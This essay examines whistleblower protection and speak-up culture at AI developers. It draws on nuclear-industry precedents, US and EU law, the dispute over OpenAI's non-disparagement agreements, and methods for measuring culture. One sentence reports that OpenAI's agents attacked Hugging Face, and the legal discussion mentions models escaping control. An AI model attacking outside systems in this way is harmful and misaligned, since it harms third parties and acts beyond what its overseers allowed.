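The NRC had published the general policy in May 1996, five months before the October order. Under the policy, the NRC expects operators to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers or the NRC, and managers review those concerns promptly and tell employees the result. *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (NRC, 2005) extends the advice to contractors, but the NRC states that the guidance is "not a requirement".

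The Millstone measure most worth copying is the Executive Review Board, which the company set up to examine serious discipline before it took effect. With such a board, a manager who wants to punish someone for speaking up has to persuade people who don't share his annoyance. Stopping a dismissal is much easier than reversing one, because by the time a court orders a company to take an employee back, she has usually taken another job and her colleagues have concluded that speaking up is risky.

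An AI developer could have a panel of the compliance officer, someone from personnel, and an engineer from another part of the company review dismissals, demotions, poor ratings and removals of access that a manager proposes for one person. The panel would ask what the person did, what happened to others who did the same, and whether the person had recently raised a concern. It should also review requests to a supplier to take a contractor off the job, because the contractor may never learn who made the request.

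The panel has to review every serious disciplinary case, even when the employee has reported nothing. If it met only for known reporters, a manager could identify an anonymous reporter by proposing to discipline her and seeing whether the panel met. The workload is manageable. If a developer with 3,000 employees dismisses 5% of them a year, the panel will see about three dismissals a week, most of them straightforward.

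Such a panel can become a formality. In 2009 the NRC ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs several reactors, to review proposed discipline in this way. In 2016 the NRC warned the operator that staff at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise concerns, and in 2017 it found that the operator had not fully complied with the 2009 order.

### The legal test, step by step

An employee who thinks she has suffered retaliation can sometimes go to court or to a government agency. American nuclear workers have two protections. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act lets them seek their job and lost pay through the Labor Department, and an NRC rule lets the regulator punish the employer. The test is worth learning because most newer American laws, including those written for AI, use nearly the same one. The employee has to show four things, each of them more likely than not:

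1. **Protected activity.** She did something the law protects. Guidance by lawyers at the NRC asks whether the employee took some action to raise or advance a nuclear safety concern, inside the company or outside it.
2. **Knowledge.** The employer knew, or at least suspected, that she had done it.
3. **Adverse action.** The employer then did something that harmed her working life. Dismissal counts, and so can a lost project or a poor rating.
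4. **Contributing factor.** Her report played some part in the decision. It doesn't have to be the main reason.

If she succeeds, the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing even if she had never reported anything. That standard is well above "more likely than not", though courts don't put a figure on it.

The fourth step is easier than it sounds. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), a case under a similar law protecting people who report financial fraud, the US Supreme Court held that an employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. An employer can therefore lose even if the manager sincerely thought he was removing a troublemaker.

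### The researcher's case

Suppose that this test applied to AI developers, and that the following happened to the evaluation researcher.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Her manager writes a budget memo proposing to cut one of his team's eight posts. He names nobody |
| 5 March | She phones the security officer about the contractors' access |
| 9 March | The store's engineer complains to her manager in an e-mail that names her |
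| 16 March | Her manager halves her computing time |
| 30 April | He gives her a poor rating, her first in three years, because two projects are late |
| 14 May | The company dismisses her and cites the February memo |

Her phone call is the protected activity, and the e-mail of 9 March proves that her manager knew about it. The company took three adverse actions: the cut in computing time, the rating and the dismissal. The cut came 11 days after her call and seven days after the complaint. The timing alone may be enough to suggest a link, and the e-mail strengthens that inference.

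The company will rely on the memo because it predates the employee's report. But the memo shows only that someone was going to lose a job, not that she was. If her manager chose her because of her poor April rating, and the rating was poor because he had halved her computing time, the company's defence depends on the retaliation it is supposed to disprove.

If the memo had named her in February and given reasons, and the file's date were genuine, the company could probably defend the dismissal, though it would still need to explain the computing time.

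The burden of proof decides unclear cases. If the judge thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway, the company loses because that falls short of "clear and convincing" evidence, though it would have won under the ordinary civil standard.

Many people miss the deadline for filing a complaint. A nuclear worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, normally counted separately for each adverse action. On these dates she would have until 10 November to challenge the dismissal, but only until 12 September to challenge the cut in computing time. She should keep a dated list of what happens from the day she reports, without taking company documents home.

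### Which laws would protect her

The nuclear law would not cover her, because she doesn't work in the nuclear industry, but California's law might. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

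SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a "critical safety incident", a term that includes some thefts of model weights. An evaluation researcher probably qualifies. The receptionist who notices a borrowed badge probably doesn't. (California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a suspected violation of law.)

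The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. These conditions may not cover some misuse of a stolen model. If a thief directs the model in a cyberattack, the attack might not count because a human is overseeing the model, though help with a biological weapon would.

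The second possibility is more promising for her. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights, and to comply with it. If the company committed in its framework to limit access to staff who need it, the contractors' access may well break the law. If the framework is vague, the same access may be lawful and her report unprotected, so staff have protection for fewer reports when their developer commits to less.

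California also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give whoever files a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. Directors do not receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing. An employee can ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues.

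The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is broader. It would protect reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, even if the lapse neither breaks a law nor threatens a catastrophe. The bill would also cover independent contractors and former employees, double any back pay, and prevent companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

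Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list gaps. Several of these would matter here:

- Staff of an outside evaluator who test a model under a partnership may have no protection against the developer.
- The bill does not mention visas, and it is unclear whether compensation would include equity that an employee has not yet earned.
- For dangers other than theft, the employee must show that the company failed "to appropriately respond", so the company can point to almost any response as a defence.

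The first gap has a precedent in a 2002 law protecting people who report financial fraud. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Gitau and colleagues campaign for whistleblowers, but anyone can check these points against the bill's text. They also say the bill gives employees six years to sue. An employee who relied on that limit could miss an earlier deadline, because she must first complain to the Labor Department, normally within 90 days, under a procedure borrowed from aviation law.

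The bill's prospects in late 2026 look poor. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) reported that more than 20 public-interest organisations had asked Congress to pass it. But PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists it as still in committee, and in August Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, showed only one as enacted, on another subject. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The idea may survive in another form, since the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's main House sponsor, includes a section against retaliation.

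From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and former workers. Once someone shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds for its actions. The AI Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, so a serious weakness in the security of model weights may be a breach. The directive is applied through the national laws of EU member states, which a researcher in San Francisco can't count on for protection.

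| | US nuclear law | California SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU AI Act and directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force | Not enacted | In force |
| Covers contractors | Yes | No, by its wording | Yes, but perhaps not outside evaluators' staff | Yes |
| Covers a lawful but dangerous weakness in weight security | No | Only if it poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe | Yes | Only if it defeats the purpose of the EU's rules |
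| Anonymous channel | Not generally required | Required of large developers | Not required | Depends on the country |
| Updates to the reporter | None set by the statute | Monthly | None | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback within 3 months |
| Updates to directors | None | Quarterly | None | None |

The details in the nuclear column may change. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) describes a broad overhaul of the NRC's rules under a 2025 executive order, which has already affected the agency's programme for dissenting staff. However, Section 211 is a statute, so only Congress can repeal it.

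Developers can strengthen protection through contracts without waiting for Congress. Google, Meta and Alibaba promise in their codes of conduct not to retaliate, according to the Future of Life Institute, but a promise is hard to enforce if the employee has to prove what her manager was thinking. A company could write the contributing-factor test into its employment contracts, require its suppliers to do the same for their staff, and let employees choose an outside arbitrator instead of a court. The protection should cover any honest report under the duty to escalate, even if the weakness reported wasn't illegal.

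### Equity and silence at OpenAI

A contract can also undermine legal protections in practice. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned. At a young company with a fast-rising valuation, that could be most of what a person owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

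Altman apologised, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Even if both statements are true, the threat could still have worked, because former employees who kept quiet gave OpenAI no reason to carry it out.

The "Right to Warn" letter appeared on 4 June. Its signatories, most of them from OpenAI, asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to support a culture of open criticism, and to protect people who go public after other routes fail. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that about half of the signatories withheld their names and that the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its Integrity Line and its Safety and Security Committee.

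In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. According to Senator Warren's office (2024), they alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up the rewards Congress had created for such reports.

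OpenAI told senators on 31 July that it had cancelled the non-criticism clauses for all current and former employees, and that its handbook let staff report to any government agency. Senator Warren's office then asked which document would govern if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted. This matters at any company, because most employees remember the handbook rather than the contract a lawyer would enforce. Anthropic also acknowledged that summer that some of its severance agreements had forbidden criticism, and said it was removing the clauses.

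SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from making contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. It does not ban every agreement that bars criticism, and neither it nor the federal bill protects an employee who goes to the press. The European directive gives the signatories more of what they wanted on this point, because it protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when earlier reports did not lead to appropriate action.

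A company can easily write an exit agreement that doesn't buy silence. Vested equity is pay, so the company should not cancel it over lawful speech or exclude critics from the occasional sales that let employees of a private company turn their equity into cash. The agreement should name the people the employee may always talk to and state that any policy that protects her better overrides it. The company should give her several weeks to read it and pay for an hour or two with her own lawyer.

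### What employers fear

Employers worry that poor performers who expect to be dismissed will report a concern just to protect their jobs, and some probably will. But these laws require a reasonable or good-faith belief, so a claim the employee knows to be false earns no protection. Even after an honest report, a company can still dismiss the employee for other reasons that it can prove. Its best defence is a record of poor work from before the report, and if there is no such record, the fault lies with the manager rather than whistleblower law. The review panel also helps, because a judge will find a dismissal easier to believe if three people without a grudge approved it.

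Managers may also stop disciplining anyone who has ever raised a concern, because the employer has to meet such a high standard of proof. The panel can reduce this real risk by deciding quickly. It should aim to answer within a week and to approve ordinary cases with little procedure.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a report about weight security may describe exactly how to steal the weights. The American laws protect disclosures to managers and officials, but not to the public, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law. It also directs state officials to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before they pass a report on. Government agencies also leak and get hacked, so any details an official needs should go through a secure channel.

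The hardest case is someone who has raised a concern and is also suspected of stealing information. Suppose the researcher who reported the contractors' access later downloads files she had no apparent reason to read. The company can't wait a week to find out why, so it should let the security officer suspend her access immediately. She should stay on full pay and get the reason in writing, and the panel should review the suspension within two working days. If the panel clears her, she has lost two days' work at most and nothing goes on her record. Her earlier report doesn't protect her from discipline if the downloads were improper.

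## Checking whether the culture works

Within a month, a developer can require employees to escalate concerns, hire a compliance officer and promise not to retaliate, yet its engineers may still keep quiet. A written policy records what the company's managers and lawyers agreed to, which may be quite different from what an engineer expects to happen if she reports an unsecured server.

AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, concedes that even an excellent policy can fail if managers ignore it or retaliate informally, or if investigators lack the time to follow up. Meta seems to be an example. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable scores for quality, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism.

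### The IAEA's self-assessment

The nuclear industry has a method for checking whether an organisation's security culture matches its policy. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, published in 2017, sets it out in six stages. The organisation explains the exercise to its staff and appoints a team. The team writes a plan, collects data, analyses them and sorts the results into three tiers. Finally, it discusses the results, submits a report and helps to draw up an action plan.

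The team collects data in four ways. The table applies them to badge-lending at an AI developer.

| Method | What the team might do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Ask whether staff would challenge someone wearing another person's badge | People know which answer is right |
| Interview | Ask about the last time they saw it happen, and what they did | People who don't trust the interviewer leave things out |
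| Document review | Count reports of lost and borrowed badges | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Observation | Watch a door for a morning | The reasons, and what people do when nobody is watching |

The team learns most where the methods disagree. If 95% of staff say they would challenge a stranger, and an observer sees 40 people hold the door for one, the staff know the rule but something stops them from following it. Perhaps challenging people feels rude, or the last person who challenged someone annoyed a vice-president. The IAEA wants the team to work out why people behave this way before recommending anything.

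Indonesia's nuclear energy agency used the method at three facilities in 2015. About half of the employees took part in the survey, an interview or both. The assessors treated security personnel as a separate group, which is sensible because they may see a site's culture differently from other employees. WINS, an institute for nuclear security managers, offers a ready-made staff survey and a five-level maturity scale, though managers are tempted to pursue the number for its own sake when the result is a single level.

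The obvious weakness is that the team works for the managers whose conduct it assesses. The IAEA notes that regulators and other outsiders could use the same method.

### Planting a weakness

A developer can also plant a weakness and time how long it takes somebody to report it. The security chief might create a store labelled as model weights, fill it with random numbers and let every contractor read it. A director should know about the test, and so should one person on the security team who can stop it if the response goes too far. The officer on call should not know, because the test also shows whether he replies within the hour and what he does next.

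As with phishing tests, the company should not record who opened the page and said nothing. It should tell the person who reported the weakness that it was a test, and thank her as if the weakness had been real. It should run few of these tests, or staff will start to assume that any open store is another exercise.

A score based on few tests is imprecise. If the company plants 12 weaknesses in a year and staff report nine, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. A fall to seven the next year would be only weak evidence that reporting had worsened. The company will probably learn more from the details, such as whether people phoned the officer or quietly told the owner.

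### How old reports ended

An assessor can draw 30 closed reports at random, including those dismissed as false alarms, and retest each weakness. If six can still be exploited, the company has been closing reports without fixing the problems, as Davis-Besse did with its clogged filters. She should also ask each reporter who gave a name whether the written answer addressed what they had reported, because the investigator may have answered an easier question.

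### Numbers that mislead

The number of reports is the simplest indicator, but it is nearly useless on its own. A low number may mean that the company is secure or that its staff are afraid to report, while a high number may mean that staff are vigilant or that the systems have many security problems. A George Washington University study cited by AIWI gives some reason to prefer a high number. It analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies and found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This doesn't show that reporting prevented the fines or lawsuits, since well-run companies may have more reports and fewer legal problems anyway.

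Other numbers are more useful if someone checks for the traps.

| Indicator | Encouraging sign | Trap | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first answer | A person replies within the deadline | Automatic e-mails count as answers, and the average hides the worst cases | Count only human replies, and look at the slowest tenth |
| Share of reports from outside the owning team | A steady or rising share | The share also rises if owners stop reporting their own mistakes | Track both counts |
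| Repeat findings | Fewer weaknesses come back | Teams describe an old weakness in new words | Have someone outside the teams match the reports |
| Careers of reporters after a year | Their pay, promotions and departures resemble those of colleagues | The numbers are small, and nobody can follow anonymous reporters | Compare them with people who had the same grade and earlier ratings |
| Share of anonymous reports | More people give their names | The share also falls if staff stop trusting the hotline | Ask about the hotline in a survey |

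Suppose 40 people gave their names when they reported concerns last year, and eight have since left. If 10% of comparable colleagues left, we would expect four of the 40 to have left. Chance alone would produce eight or more departures about 4% of the time, and some of the eight may have reported a concern because they were already unhappy and planning to leave. The figure therefore doesn't prove retaliation, but a director should read the eight files.

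AIWI wants companies to publish figures like these, including complaints of retaliation and how satisfied the people who reported concerns were. It cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, which found that 54% published some statistics on their cases. None of the six AI developers that AIWI tracks publishes any.

### One frightened team

A survey can reach people who have never reported anything, but its average can hide the answers that matter most. Suppose a developer asks its 3,000 employees whether they could report a weakness in another team's system without harming their careers. If one team of 40 runs the storage for model weights and its manager punishes bad news, that team's answers would barely change the average.

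| Group | Employees | Answered | Agreed | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage team | 40 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 2,960 | 1,788 | 1,520 | 85% |
| Whole company | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,523 | 85% |

The 40 people on the storage team are among the most likely to notice someone copying the weights, but they felt less safe than everyone else. This lowered the company's figure by only 0.4 percentage points, and the chief executive is pleased with the resulting 85%.

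The 1,200 employees who didn't answer are a bigger problem. The true figure is 51% if none of them would have agreed, 71% if half would have, and 91% if all would have, and nobody can tell which is closest from the answers alone. Frightened people may skip the survey because they doubt that it is anonymous, or they may be the most eager to answer because they have no other outlet. An outside firm could phone a random sample of those who didn't answer and ask them the same question. Comparing response rates between teams can also help. In this example, 30% of the storage team answered, compared with 60% elsewhere, which would be a reason to interview the team even if all 12 who answered had agreed.

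Breaking the results down by team can reveal answers that were meant to stay confidential. If the company publishes a department's total and the results for two of its three teams, the third team's manager can work out that team's answers by subtraction. An outside firm should therefore hold the raw answers, release results only for groups of perhaps ten or more, and check that nobody can work out the withheld results from the published ones. This would leave out a team of eight, even a frightened one, so the assessors should interview everyone in teams that small.

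### Culture scores and plant performance

All this effort assumes that culture affects how well an organisation performs. The most thorough test of this in the nuclear industry is Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of them worked for the US nuclear regulator and the third for the industry's institute, which owns the survey data they used.

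In the summer of 2010, the researchers sent the survey to about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of the country's sites. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, or about 46 per site. Respondents rated statements about their plant on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped the weaker statements and kept 60, which fell into nine groups such as management commitment and questioning attitude. They then compared each site's average score with its performance in 2010 and 2011.

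A correlation runs from −1 to 1. A negative correlation here means that sites with higher culture scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

| Problem measured | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Rate of human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
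| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries at work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The significant correlations for the overall score ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so culture scores accounted for 7–21% of the variation between sites. If both measures followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.37 would mean that the better-scoring of two sites had fewer shutdowns about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Culture scores are therefore related to plant performance, but they predict any particular plant's performance only weakly.

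The whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Morrow and colleagues compared the overall score with 11 measures in each of two years, and 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. They describe the links as generally stronger in the same year than in the next (2011), but this is less clear for the overall score, because six of its 11 correlations were stronger in 2011.

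The study states plainly that it cannot show that culture caused the results. It surveyed each site only once, and workers at a plant that has just had three emergency shutdowns may rate its culture lower because of them. Good managers, or an owner with money to spend, could also produce both a happy workforce and reliable pumps. Some of the measures also come from inspectors' judgements about matters close to culture, such as how well a plant finds and fixes its problems, so a correlation with the survey is less surprising.

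Research in other industries gives similar figures. Morrow and colleagues cite reviews that found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude between culture scores and accidents or injuries. They also cite a five-year study in which a group's safety climate predicted how safely people behaved, but not the accident rate in the following year. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) conclude more confidently from much the same literature that "as safety culture improves, so does safety performance". But comparing different plants at one moment doesn't show what happens when a plant's culture improves.

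In the nuclear study, staff gave their highest ratings, 6.54 out of 7 on average, to statements about themselves, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". This group of questions had the weakest links to performance. Low scores for questioning attitude were associated with more complaints to the regulator in both years. A developer surveying its staff will therefore learn little by asking whether they care about security, and more by asking whether their colleagues report what they see.

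The study does not give a score above which a culture counts as healthy. There is even less evidence for weight security. Unlike reactor shutdowns, which happen often enough for researchers to count, thefts of model weights are rare, and a company may not know it has suffered one.

### Culture as something to install

Kroll and colleagues object to the idea, which a manager might take from this research, that a good culture can be assembled from parts. They argue that safety emerges from how people, incentives and machines interact, so an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. They warn of "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" and of standards that are easy to game. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that one of the plane's subsystems had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots hadn't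 been told about, and fatal crashes followed.

A speak-up hotline copied from a nuclear plant could fail in the same way, because staff may reasonably expect less from a hotline that isn't backed by a regulator with the power to stop the work.

The criticism is largely right, but the parts can still be useful. Kroll and colleagues recommend some of them, including senior safety posts and rewards for habitual critics. A literature review for the NRC called for more attention to how organisations create a safety culture and how its traits affect one another. A developer could help fill this gap by introducing a change, such as the panel that reviews discipline, to its teams in random order over a year. If the teams that already have the panel report more planted weaknesses than those still waiting, the panel has probably helped. This would need dozens of teams, and staff who move between them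 would make the result less clear, but it would be better evidence of cause than the nuclear industry has.

### The EU's indicators

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to manage large-scale risks. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR. Measure 8.3 asks them to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what one looks like:

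- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can challenge decisions about risk.
- Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know the channels.
- Staff use the internal channels, and the company responds appropriately, a point that ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, also picks out.
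- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, for example on its website, as Future of Life Institute (2025) notes.
- The company does not retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about such risks.

The list is better than most because it covers what staff do and feel as well as what the company has written. But the items are examples, so a signatory can leave some out, and the code sets no response rate or passing score for the survey. The nuclear critic Lochbaum (2014) made a similar complaint in *NRC and Safety Culture* about the American regulator's non-binding policy statement.

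Developers can also easily put the right words in a policy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a section on promoting a healthy risk culture, and anyone may copy it. METR warns that it does not believe the document reduces risks to acceptable levels.

The European Commission has been able to demand information from developers since August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could ask for the survey questions, response rates and results by team, but it will still struggle to detect quiet retaliation unless the victim contacts it. Partly for this reason, the experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers, and the Commission's AI Office opened one in November 2025.

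### Ratings and staff surveys

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known outside rating. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Three of the four indicators in the governance category concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and the company's reporting culture and track record.

| Company | Governance and accountability |
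|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| Meta | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The experts can do little more than compare published documents and notice public scandals. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. The institute also surveyed the nine companies, but four did not answer. The institute's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the company dismissed its three safety researchers, so the C reflects neither event.

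The track record is the hardest part to judge from outside. In its 2025 evidence on Anthropic, the institute noted no publicly known cases of whistleblowing or retaliation since its previous edition. Like a low number of internal reports, this is ambiguous. It could mean that Anthropic treats its staff well or that nobody dared to speak.

Companies' own answers need checking too. In 2025 Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its policy sets deadlines for every stage of a report and lets staff go to regulators if the company misses them. Yet AIWI says that Google ranked among the bottom three in an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands. Google's answer and the evaluation may cover different documents from different years, but the answer alone gives a much better impression of the company's system.

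In AIWI's anonymous survey of staff at AI developers, many did not know their company's reporting channels, and some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or was even a trap. One person felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such fears would not appear in any policy document. But AIWI doesn't say on its campaign page how many people it asked or how it found them, and people with a grievance may be more likely to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers. The answers show that these fears exist inside AI developers, but not how common they are or which company has the most.

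### Auditors and regulators

An auditor with access to the company could find out more. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine governance records and interview staff as well as test models. They suggest four levels of assurance, ranging from the best current practice to a level at which an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Because culture changes slowly, they recommend reviewing it in depth from time to time, with extra reviews after serious incidents.

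The value of the interviews depends on who picks the interviewees. An auditor should draw names at random from the payroll and include contractors and recent leavers. If the company chooses, as OpenAI largely does under its agreement with Apollo Research, the auditor may never meet the storage team. Even a good auditor visits for only a few weeks, when everyone is on their best behaviour, and she may want the company to hire her again. Brundage and colleagues recognise this conflict of interest and suggest cooling-off periods and other ways to pay for audits. They also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and might win some of the new auditing business.

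Auditors also need someone who can act on what they find. Mitch and colleagues, in RAND's comparison of seven American security regimes, found that the successful regimes combine capable leadership, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance and means to enforce it. Security gaps were more common where one of these was weak. The researchers then sketched four options for AI and judged how each might perform.

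| Option | How outsiders would check | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | Audits, inspections, government hacking tests, whistleblower reports | High | Heavy |
| Approval to sell to the federal government | Incident reports, scans for weaknesses, periodic outside audits | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Incident reports, scans for weaknesses, periodic outside audits | Medium to low | Light |
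| Self-regulation with government help | No formal checks | Low | None |

These ratings are informed judgements about schemes that don't exist yet. RAND's subject is security controls rather than culture, and a scan can find an open server without revealing that five engineers already knew about it. Only the government-enforced option lists whistleblower reports among its checks, so it is the most likely to reveal what those engineers knew. It would still depend on officials acting on what they hear, which NRC officials did not do about the fuel transfers at Millstone.
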